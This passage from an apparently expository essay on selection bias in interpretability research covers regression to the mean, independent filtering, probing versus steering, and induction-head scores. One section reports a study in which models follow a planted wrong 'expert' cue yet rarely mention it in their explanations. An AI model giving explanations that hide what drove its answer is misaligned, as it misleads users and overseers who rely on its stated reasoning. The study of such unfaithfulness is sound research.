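With $\rho = 0.6$ and a quarter of the variance coming from sampling, $r$ is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, the case worked out above. If the researcher uses four times as many prompts, the sampling share drops from 25% to about 8%, so $r$ falls to 0.17. The standard error also halves, and the bias falls to roughly a quarter of its former size.

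As in a sweep, noise that all the sites share does no harm. If famous landmarks produce larger activations and larger effects at every site, a sample with many of them does not change how the sites rank.

The researcher can remove this leak altogether by calculating the scores on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another, independently drawn set. This also works for scores based on effects, so separate prompts satisfy the independence premise whether or not the choice is blind to the outcome.

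Even for a single prompt, a score computed from activations can also predict the effect, because later activations determine the output. A head in the last layer adds its output directly to the final vector, which the model rescales and multiplies by a fixed matrix to get the logits. If the researcher ignores the rescaling, she can estimate how removing the head would change any logit without removing it. A score built from such activations can closely match the effect, with $\rho$ near 1. The danger is greatest at layers that already encode the answer.

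### When the baseline is part of the effect

Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a case where the selection looks especially harmless, but noise alone can produce an apparent effect. Researchers record how often neurons fire before and after a manipulation, and the population as a whole doesn't change. They then divide the neurons by their baseline activity. Activity rises in the neurons that started low and falls in those that started high, so the manipulation seems to push the two groups in opposite directions.

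The grouping used only data from before the manipulation, but the baseline enters the change with a minus sign:

$$\text{change} = \text{second measurement} - \text{baseline}$$

A neuron whose baseline measurement was too high by chance is more likely to end up in the high group, and its second measurement will usually be closer to its true rate. This is regression to the mean. Suppose the true rates average 10 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 3, both measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the manipulation does nothing. On average, a neuron measured at 15 has a true rate of

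$$10 + \frac{3^2}{3^2+2^2}\,(15-10) \approx 13.5$$

so it will appear to fall by about 1.5. A neuron measured at 5 will appear to rise by as much. If the researchers split the neurons in half, the upper half appears to fall by 0.9 on average and the lower half to rise by 0.9.

The same mistake can also produce a correlation. Makin and Orban de Xivry mention researchers who correlate the response after a manipulation with the change in response, which is calculated partly from that same later response. If the responses before and after the manipulation were unrelated and had equal variance, this correlation would still be 0.71.

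If a researcher grouped a model's neurons by their average activation on 50 prompts, then measured the effect of steering with steered runs on 50 different prompts, neurons with low averages would appear to rise and those with high averages to fall even if steering did nothing. Using the same 50 prompts for both the ordinary and steered runs cancels most of the error, because a neuron that is unusually active on those prompts is unusually active in both runs. The safest option is to group the neurons on one set of prompts and do both runs on another. In a patching sweep, every site is compared with the same ordinary run, so chance error in that run can't favour one site over another.

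### Independent filtering in genetics

Geneticists faced a closely related problem when they began to measure thousands of genes at once. They wanted to find genes that were more active in one group of patients than in another, but testing every gene required a severe correction for the number of tests. Many researchers first discarded the genes that looked uninformative, which left fewer tests to correct for. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, worked out when this is legitimate.

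Their condition is that, for every gene without a real difference, the distribution of the statistic used to test must not depend on the value of the statistic used to filter. If so, the ordinary p-values remain correct after filtering. For genes with a real difference, the two statistics should correlate, because otherwise the filter removes them as readily as the others. In *Filtering, FDR and power*, van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) put the requirement in terms of p-values. The correction for multiple tests is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove a gene without a real difference whatever its p-value.

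Bourgon and colleagues tried two filters on 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, 37 with a particular mutation and 42 without it. One filter removed the genes that varied least across all the patients, ignoring who had the mutation, and increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. The other removed the genes with the lowest average activity. When it removed more than a quarter of the genes, it gave substantially fewer discoveries than no filter. Removing half the genes at random roughly halved the discoveries. Both filters satisfy the condition for the standard t-test if the measurements are independent and normally distributed, but only the first removed the right genes.

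They also show that a filter can ignore the group labels and still break the condition. Suppose a researcher uses a clustering algorithm to sort patients into two clusters by gene activity, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and tests those genes for a difference between the real groups. If some genes differ strongly between the groups, the clusters will probably match the groups. The filter statistic is then identical to the test statistic, so the researcher has in effect tested every gene and kept the extreme ones. The equivalent in a language model would be to cluster prompts by their activations and choose the head that differs most between the clusters. If the activations separate the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, the researcher has in effect chosen the head by the outcome, even though she never used the model's answers.

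In their other example, the filter by overall variance, which was safe with the standard t-test, isn't safe with a popular alternative that improves each gene's variance estimate by using information from all the other genes. The filter removes many genes with small variances, so the model used to share that information no longer fits the genes that remain. In a simulation of 5,000 genes with no real differences and two samples per group, this produced too many p-values close to zero. A researcher therefore has to check whether a score is independent for the particular test she will use.

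The condition is also weaker than what a patching study requires, since it applies only to genes without a real difference. It controls the false positive rate but doesn't guarantee that the estimated size of a real difference is right. The variance filter tends to inflate that estimate, because a large measured difference between the groups increases the overall variance. With three patients per group, Bourgon and colleagues found that removing the less variable half of the genes and then testing at $p < 0.01$ was roughly equivalent to testing all the genes at that level and requiring a measured difference of at least a factor of 1.35. Genes whose true difference is close to that limit therefore count as discoveries mainly when noise has pushed the measured difference above it. A researcher who only wants to know whether a head matters needs independence only for heads that have no effect.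 If she also wants to report a recovery of 0.55 as the head's contribution, the noise has to average zero at every value of the score, whatever the true effect.

### Choosing on a sum and testing a difference

Studies of electrical brain activity give an example of a score that uses the data under test and is still independent of the noise. Researchers record the voltage at many electrodes for about a second while people see two kinds of stimuli, A and B. They want to know whether the response differs between A and B, but don't know exactly when or at which electrodes to look.

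Brooks, Zoumpoulaki and Bowman (2017), in *Data-driven region-of-interest selection without inflating Type I error rate*, simulated 10,000 such experiments in which A and B didn't differ, with 16 participants and 50 trials per condition. When they tested A against B at the time point where the two differed most, about 75% of the experiments gave a significant result. With more electrodes to choose from, the rate reached 100%. When they instead pooled the trials from both conditions and tested the difference at the peak of the pooled average, the rate stayed at about 5%, however many electrodes they used.

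This works because the errors in a sum and a difference can cancel. Let the two conditions have $n_A$ and $n_B$ trials and the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ per trial, and give each trial equal weight in the pooled average. With $N = n_A + n_B$, the covariance between the pooled average and the difference is

$$\frac{n_A}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n_A} - \frac{n_B}{N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n_B} = 0$$

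If the noise is normal, zero covariance means independence. A peak in the pooled average then gives no information about which condition had the more favorable noise.

The usual way to process such data is to average each condition and then average the two results. With equal numbers of trials, this matches the pooled average, taken over all trials together. With unequal numbers it doesn't, and the correlation between the score and the tested difference becomes $(n_B - n_A)/N$. For 10 trials of A and 90 of B, the correlation is 0.8, so the score is far from blind to the difference. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, confirmed the pattern in simulations with splits from 10/90 to even. The average of averages made the smaller condition look stronger, most of all at 10/90, while the pooled average was unbiased at every split.

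Their result also shows that bias depends on whether the errors in the selection and test results correlate, which the weights alone don't determine. This corrects a rule proposed by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, that selection and test are safe if their weights are orthogonal (the products sum to zero), the conditions have equal numbers of trials, and successive trials don't correlate. With three trials of A and four of B, the weights of the pooled average are 3/7 and 4/7, and those of the difference are +1 and −1. The products sum to −1/7, so the weights aren't orthogonal, yet selecting by the pooled average is unbiased. Selecting by the average of averages is biased, even though its weights are orthogonal to those of the difference.

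The pooled average fails when the noise differs between the conditions, as Brooks and colleagues warn. With equal numbers of trials and twice as much noise variance in A as in B, the noise in the pooled average has a correlation of 1/3 with the noise in the difference between A and B. An interpretability researcher could easily face this problem if she chose neurons for their high average activation over harmful and harmless requests and then tested whether they respond more to the harmful ones, because harmful requests may be more varied.

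The method also keeps only a test of the difference unbiased. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, a paper on how brains replay sequences of past experiences, chooses where to look by the average of forward and backward replay. According to the paper, a test of forward or backward replay alone would be biased there, because each correlates with that average.

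### Choosing by one signal and testing its link to another

Griffiths, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, used a different kind of independence. They scanned 21 people with fMRI while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The participants saw videos or heard melodies and later tried to recall them. The researchers wanted to know whether the brain carries more information about a stimulus when slow electrical rhythms, between 8 and 30 cycles per second, are weaker.

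They first searched the fMRI data for regions where activity patterns were more similar for the same video or melody than for different ones. Within those regions, they calculated how much information about the stimulus each trial contained and related this to the strength of the rhythms on the same trial. Weaker rhythms went with more information for melodies and for recalled videos. For videos that people were watching, the relationship was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.054$).

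The researchers used the fMRI data both to help choose the regions and to run the test. But they chose regions by the average amount of information in each, and then tested whether information and rhythms rise and fall together from trial to trial. Noise that raises an average has no particular tendency to create such a relationship. For normally distributed data, the sample average and the sample covariance are exactly independent. Real data are never quite normal, so some inflation is possible, but it should be far smaller than if the researchers had searched for the regions with the strongest relationship.

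They didn't test their hypothesis on recalled melodies, because the search found no region with reliable information about those melodies. Elsewhere, they plotted the rhythms at electrodes they had picked because a test had already found a change there, and told readers not to draw statistical conclusions from that plot.

### Independence doesn't make a finding new

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, distinguishes two kinds of circular analysis. In one, researchers mistake noise for a result, and others then fail to replicate it. In the other, they test a new idea against a null model that leaves out something already known, and the idea passes because it restates that knowledge. Results of this second kind may replicate perfectly. He estimates that it has affected more than three thousand network neuroscience studies over a decade.

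Independence between the score and the noise removes only selection bias. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to find where the landmark's identity is easiest to read, and the best location is the landmark's own tokens in an early layer. She copies the activations there from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Paris". The recovery is close to 1, and the estimate has no selection bias. But she has done little more than replace one landmark's name with another's, and the model's answer was already known to depend on the name.

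## Choosing the layer where a variable can be read

Researchers who choose a layer from activations alone usually rank the layers by how well a probe can read a variable from each one, such as the landmark in a prompt, the harmfulness of a request or the emotion in a text. They save the activations at every layer for a set of labelled prompts, train one probe per layer on some of the prompts, and score each probe on the rest. They then fix their choice to the layer with the best score and intervene there on new prompts.

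The score has to come from prompts outside the training set. An activation in a mid-sized model has about 4,000 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 500 prompts can almost always label those prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random. Every layer would therefore look ideal if scored on the training set. A common score on the remaining prompts is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one.

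Scores often have no sharp peak across layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared layers in several language models and found that the AUROC varied little from three-eighths of the depth upward. For truthfulness in a Qwen model, layer 16 scored 0.961 and the best layer 0.967. For sentiment in a Llama model, the best layer changed from 14 to 16 when the researchers chose the probe direction on one part of the data and scored it on another. An unstable peak doesn't bias the effect measured on new prompts, but it makes the choice of layer partly arbitrary.

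### A cue that models follow but rarely mention

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Arshia Eftekharizadeh used a readability rule to study how language models explain their own answers. An explanation might draw on whatever produced the answer, or it might be a plausible story made up from the answer alone. Telling these apart requires answers with a known cause.

Eftekharizadeh created such a cause by adding a misleading sentence to multiple-choice questions: "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." X was always a wrong option. Over 2,116 questions, three models answered X about 22% of the time without the sentence, and adding it raised that rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. They attributed the answer to the added sentence in 0.4% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.4% for Qwen3-8B.

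The cue could still influence an explanation that doesn't mention it. To test this, Eftekharizadeh gave each model the question with the cue, an answer fixed at X, and the words "Why did you choose (X)? Because". A second version of each prompt was identical except that the expert in the cue named a different wrong option, X′. The answer stayed fixed at X in both versions, so any intervention could change only the explanation.

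The study divided the questions into a development split of 202, a selection split of 298 and a test split of 1,616. It assigned each question using a hash of its identifier, a value computed from the characters by a fixed rule, so nobody could move a question after seeing a result. Eftekharizadeh built the method and chose the layer on the development split, checked the procedure on the selection split, and analysed the test split once. The runs used only 40 of the development questions, 60 of the selection questions and, depending on the model, between 200 and 500 of the test questions.

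The main design rule was that "the site is never chosen by the outcome of the intervention", so Eftekharizadeh ranked the layers by how well the cue could be read from each one.

### Scoring a layer by how well it predicts the change in activations

The cue can name up to seven options, so a single direction can't represent it. Eftekharizadeh first tried using one, by averaging the change in activations from X to X′ over all questions. The 20 development questions had 14 different pairs of options, and a change from A to C doesn't necessarily point in the same direction as a change from E to B. One question accounted for 84% of the result. Eftekharizadeh abandoned this version before using it in any intervention.

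The replacement gives every option its own vector. The activation for question $i$ with a cue naming option $c$ is

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the part specific to the question, $\beta_c$ the part specific to the option, and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ the noise. Subtracting the activation under the original cue from the one under the other cue cancels $\alpha_i$ and leaves the change

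$$d_i = \beta_{X'_i} - \beta_{X_i} + \text{noise}$$

Least squares then gives estimates $\hat\beta_c$ of the option vectors. Combining questions that switch from A to C with questions that switch from C to E also helps predict a switch from A to E.

The score for layer $L$ is the share of the change that these estimates predict:

$$R^2_{\text{cue}}(L) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert d_i - (\hat\beta_{X'_i} - \hat\beta_{X_i})\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

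Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into five groups, or folds, and made out-of-fold predictions, meaning that the prediction for each question came from a fit to the other four groups. A score of 1 means the prediction is exact, and 0 means it is no better than predicting no change. If the squared change averages 10 and the squared error averages 0.5, the score is 0.95. Calculating the score requires the activations and the options named by the cues, but not the model's answers or the effect of any edit.

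All activations came from the last token of the question prompt, where the model is about to answer. Eftekharizadeh edited them along the direction

$$v = \frac{\hat\beta_{X'} - \hat\beta_X}{\lVert \hat\beta_{X'} - \hat\beta_X\rVert}$$

in two ways. Erasing removes the component along $v$, and replacing gives it the value it has under the other cue:

$$\text{erase: } h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle v \qquad \text{replace: } h \leftarrow h + \big(\langle h(X'), v\rangle - \langle h, v\rangle\big)v$$

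Here $h(X')$ is the activation at the same place under the other cue. If the component is −1 under the original cue and 4 under the other, erasing sets it to 0 and replacing sets it to 4. Neither edit has a strength that a researcher could adjust until the edit works.

The outcome was the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. Eftekharizadeh measured how far an edit moved these probabilities towards those under the other cue, as a fraction of how far changing the cue itself moved them. An effect of 1 means the edit moved them as far as changing the cue did.

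Eftekharizadeh compared each edit with two controls. The first used directions fitted in the same way, but with the option labels scrambled separately for each training question. The second used a random direction drawn to match the spread of the activations. An effect met the study's criterion if its 95% interval excluded zero, the control's effect was less than half as large even at the upper end of its uncertainty, and the control's effect was within 0.10 of zero.

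### Highly readable layers with almost no effect

The best layers were very early, and the cue was easy to read there. The table gives results on the test split, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | Layer | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 | 0.938 | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.972 | −0.00001 (−0.00015 to 0.00013) | 0.00012 (0.00001 to 0.00022) |
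| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 0.955 | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 0.941 | −0.0006 (−0.0013 to 0.0001) | 0.00047 (0.00020 to 0.00075) |

The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was only 0.28% as large as that of a real cue swap. It was statistically clear and exceeded the effect of the random directions for all three random seeds, so a comparison with random directions alone would have given a positive result. But the directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size.

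A shuffled fit can have an effect because it still combines real differences between activations under different cues. Its directions therefore tend to lie among the dimensions that change with the cue, although they no longer match the right pair of options. This makes it a demanding control that suits a claim about which option the cue named. The control is imperfect because shuffling also produces three to four times as many distinct pairs of options as the real data contain.

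The effects were even smaller in the two Qwen models. In Qwen3-8B, replacing had about 0.01% of the effect of a cue swap. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit had a detectable effect, and erasing along the random directions did more than erasing along the cue direction. The models' written explanations almost never changed either. In one run with Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measurements of the effect on the written text were exactly zero.

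Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models, under the same rules. Replacing met the criterion in all three runs and against both controls. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled directions and twelve times as large as those along the random ones, so edit size alone might explain the difference. The cue swap also changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer X. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems, and didn't rescale anything afterwards.

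In the same model, erasing had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection split, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035, and neither control had a clear effect. On the test split, the estimate was −0.0006 and its interval included zero. A search over layers can't have caused this difference, because Eftekharizadeh had chosen the layer by R². But testing two edits in each of four models produced eight intervals on the selection split. If no edit had a real effect and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one interval excluded zero would still be about one in three.

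### Encoded or used

The main objection to this design is that R² is highest where the cue is most literally encoded, which may not be where the model uses it. The option's letter is in the prompt, and an attention head in an early layer can copy it to the last token. Later layers mix the copy with other information, which makes the letter harder to predict. In Llama-3.2-3B, R² on the development split was 0.94 at layer 2 and 0.59 at layer 12, but this difference isn't evidence that layer 2 matters more for the explanation.

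Later layers can also easily bypass an edit at layer 2, because the edit doesn't change the activations at the cue's own tokens. Attention heads in those layers can read the option from these tokens again, so the explanation could depend heavily on the cue even if erasing one early copy has no effect. The null results therefore give little information about other layers and positions.

Comparing two of the models supports the objection. The cue changed the answer by 64 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 30 in Llama-3.2-1B, yet R² was almost the same (0.955 and 0.941, both at layer 2). So R² didn't reflect how strongly the cue influenced behaviour.

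Eftekharizadeh accepts most of this, and treats a failed test as "not established" for that edit and site, never as proof that the explanation doesn't depend on the cue. He also argues that choosing the layer by a pilot intervention's effect would be worse, because it would bias the test that follows. Researchers who want a rule that favours layers where the model uses the variable have to set it before they see any outcomes, and Eftekharizadeh didn't add one after the null result.

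This reply justifies not searching the other layers afterwards, since such a search could introduce selection bias into any positive result. But skipping the search doesn't make the null results more informative. Eftekharizadeh could also have avoided the bias without choosing the layer by readability, by comparing the effects at all layers on the 298 selection questions and then testing the best layer on the 1,616 test questions, which weren't used to choose it.

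### How often the most readable layer is also the most effective

Barez and colleagues give several reasons why a probe can succeed without finding anything the model uses. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the variable, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech, or later layers may never use the information. Researchers can find out how often this leads to a poor choice of layer by measuring both probe accuracy and the effect of intervening at every layer.

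In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They steered each model towards an emotion at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to measure the emotion in the text the model wrote. This took 16,800 generated texts for the first model alone. The table compares the layer where a probe read emotion best with the layer where steering worked best, and gives the correlation between the two curves.

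| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues describe therefore compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the increase at layer 27. This ratio is also imprecise, because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero and the interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

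Before the models were compared, the two curves were defined as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. Only the distance between the peaks met this standard. The result for MiniCPM-o is also weaker than it looks in the table. Steering that model towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so the location of its steering peak may be mostly noise.

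In the earlier example with 1,024 heads, a correlation of around 0.5 was enough to find a head with half the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the correlation was similar, at 0.45, but the layer with the highest score had almost no effect. The probe's accuracy kept rising up to the last layer, whereas steering stopped working several layers earlier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the next word already being determined by the late layers. *Have I Seen Enough?* avoided this problem by excluding layers that encode the answer.

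They also tried to predict the steering curve from readability and remaining depth:

$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta) \times \max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

On this account, steering works at layers where the probe's accuracy is above a threshold $\theta$ and more than $\tau$ layers remain. The predicted peak was correct for Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM-o. The two successes are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single peak. Still, it is plausible that steering needs enough later layers to act on the change, and a researcher could add a minimum number of remaining layers to a readability rule before seeing any effects.

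In speech recognition, the layers where a probe reads a variable best were close to the best layers for steering in one case but not in another. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried to reduce errors for groups of speakers whose speech is recognised less accurately by steering activations towards those of better-recognised groups. For speakers' sex in the Whisper model, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.004. The probe did best at layer 9 and steering at layer 23. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. None of the improvements they retested reached 0.7 percentage points, so noise may explain part of the mismatch between probe accuracy and steering benefit.

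In some models, the most readable layer was also a good place to intervene. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) trained probes to distinguish reasoning steps that make progress from steps that don't, using 80% of 2,000 labelled steps for training and 20% for scoring. In four Qwen3 models, the probes' AUROC was highest at about 60 to 80% of the depth, and the paper reports that steering also worked best at these layers. In the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe along the intervention's direction was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where the intervention also had its largest effect. But the probe was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, so probing narrowed the search to those layers but did not single out layer 5.

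Choosing a layer because a variable can be read there can also miss the sites where intervening changes the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Patching the object tokens in middle layers changed the models' counts, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from these tokens, but patching them did not change the models' counts.

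Even at a well-chosen layer, a null result may come from editing too little of the network. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model along a probe's direction at one layer, chosen because probes did well there, but the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes at later layers showed that the shift appeared at the steered layer and disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing itself. When a range of layers was steered instead, the shift lasted until the output.

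### The direction matters as well as the layer

A probe gives a direction as well as a score, but the model may not use the direction that reads a variable best. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, and identified which ones a probe relied on and which ones the model's output was sensitive to. Changing features that only the probe relied on altered its reading but not the model's behaviour, while changing features shared by both groups altered both the reading and the behaviour.

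How researchers train the probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probe directions with directions fitted to the outcomes of interventions. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions close to the outcome-based ones. Without such a penalty, probes tended to favour features that failed under intervention. Researchers can add the penalty without looking at any outcome, so it is an easy way to improve an outcome-blind method.

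Some researchers select layers by readability, then use the measured effects in a limited way. For each combination of probe, model and dataset, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) took the five layers with the best probe scores, intervened at each, and reported the layer with the median effect. This method still uses the outcome, but it causes much less bias than reporting the layer with the largest effect. If all five layers had the same true effect and independent, symmetric errors, the median would be right on average, while the largest would be too high. The median also represents a typical readable layer, so the result depends less on one unlucky choice.

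### Readable early in training, but not yet causal

Most of these studies examined fully trained models. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked whether variables become readable and causally effective at the same time during training. Xun tested four families of tasks on six sizes of Pythia, a set of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. The models range from 160 million to 12 billion weights. Xun used eight snapshots of each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, which gave 192 combinations of task family, model size and snapshot.

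For each combination, Xun measured three things:

- how well a linear probe could read the target variable from the residual stream at a chosen site
- how well the model's own answer score, the logit of the right answer minus the highest other logit, separated the labelled cases
- how much this answer score changed when Xun added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction, compared with random directions of the same length

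The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 in every model from the first snapshot on. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last snapshot. Steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and snapshot, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions.

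Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made it less likely. All four occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, in the 12-billion model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. About two such results would appear by chance among 48 independent tests, so the single positive one is weak evidence. The cluster of early negative effects is harder to attribute to chance, although Xun noticed the pattern only afterwards.

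Xun describes variables as becoming readable first and causal later, but there is little evidence that they become causal later. No model had a clear positive effect at the end of training, so the data mainly show variables that were readable but not causal along the probe's direction. The paper also reports that readability came first in 11 of 11 units, but it counted only units whose milestones occurred in the expected order. Tests of both of Xun's preregistered hypotheses about when control emerges were indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, but Xun's own rules allowed it to be rated no higher than "weak".

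Probe scores were near-perfect after 1,000 steps, so the variable was probably visible in the wording of the prompts, like the option letter in Eftekharizadeh's cue. At that stage, the largest models could barely use it to answer. The component along the probe's direction then grew up to 57-fold during training, but adding to it still had only a tiny effect. Xun takes this to mean that the models represented the variable more and more strongly but relied on that component less and less.

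The added vector always had length 1, which complicates the comparison across training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the natural component had a typical size of 0.038 at the first snapshot and 2.16 at the last, so the same edit was about 26 times the natural size at first and less than half of it at the end. Some of the early harm may come from pushing the activations far outside their usual range. The late null results are less likely to be due to a weak edit, because Xun also tried other strengths there and found no effect.

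The measurements were noisier in larger models. In the two largest, a random direction typically had an effect of about 0.03, more than the largest effect of any probe direction in the study (0.016), so a small real effect could have gone unnoticed. But a change of 0.016 in the answer score would move a probability of 50% by less than half a percentage point, so missing it would hardly matter for steering. Xun tested only one site in each combination, so we can't tell from the study whether a less readable layer would have responded.

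## Choosing by attention patterns, unit responses and geometry

Researchers can also rank sites without training a probe, using a fixed formula based on attention weights, the responses of single units, or the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. Even a formula that uses only activations may depend on outcomes, because its designers may have adjusted it after seeing which sites worked.

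### Heads that attend to repeated text

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", most models will answer "Rome". Many researchers have attributed this ability to induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later repeats "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

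Much of the evidence goes back to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), which measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models, this gap grew when induction heads appeared during training, and removing these heads reduced it. But removing most other heads seemed to increase it. Because the gap is a difference between two losses, or prediction errors, it can grow even when the model gets worse at both positions. For example, if removing a head raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.5 and the loss at the 500th from 2.6 to 2.9, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.6.

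Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again:

$$S(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the head's attention from the second copy of token $i$ to the token after the first copy. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to between 0 and 1.

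Random text has no grammar or meaning, so a head can only score well by matching repeats. It also has nothing in common with the later test prompts, which rules out the leak through shared prompts. The score does use the correct continuation of the random text, because the token a head is scored on is also the correct next token. This is harmless because the test prompts have different continuations.

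Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with function vector (FV) heads, which they chose by causal effect. To score a head, they averaged its output over ordinary prompts for a task, each with ten worked examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. For the ablation tests, they scored the FV heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, four of which were variations on tasks from the original set.

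The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and in the rest 5–15% of the induction heads were also FV heads (one to three out of about 20 in a model with 1,024 heads). But the scores were related. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were in about the same range for FV score.

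Ablating function vector (FV) heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two had similar effects. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but left intact any induction head that was also among the top 2% of FV heads. In models above one billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads. Ablating FV heads still reduced accuracy a lot with the top induction heads left intact.

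Unlike the first test, the second uses outcomes to select heads, because it uses the FV scores to discard the induction heads that had large effects on similar tasks. It shows that attending to repeats isn't enough to make a head important for these tasks, but it doesn't show that the original set, which had an effect in the first test, was unimportant. For heads that score highly on both measures, it is hard to say how much of their effect comes from induction, particularly as many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training.

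The FV heads also had an advantage in this comparison because Yin and Steinhardt had chosen them for their effect on tasks of the same kind. On the older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. A score based on attention isn't tuned to either outcome, so it can work well for one and badly for the other.

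The layers from which the random heads are drawn also matter, because induction heads cluster in the early and middle layers, and removing a head there may do more or less damage than removing one elsewhere. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) controls for layer by ablating the 2% of heads with the highest copy scores in each layer and comparing them with the same number of random heads from that layer.

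### Units that respond more to sentences than to non-words

A standard way to find the language areas of a person's brain is to look for voxels that respond more to English sentences than to strings of non-words, such as "REDENTION ZOOD CRE". Researchers call such a contrast a localizer. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses the difference between the two responses, calculated separately for each person, to measure how selective a voxel is for language.

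AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models. For each unit $j$, they compared the size of its activations on the two kinds of text with a t-test, whose statistic in its usual form is

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_{j,\text{sentences}} - \bar a_{j,\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{j,\text{sentences}}/n_{\text{sentences}} + s^2_{j,\text{non-words}}/n_{\text{non-words}}}}$$

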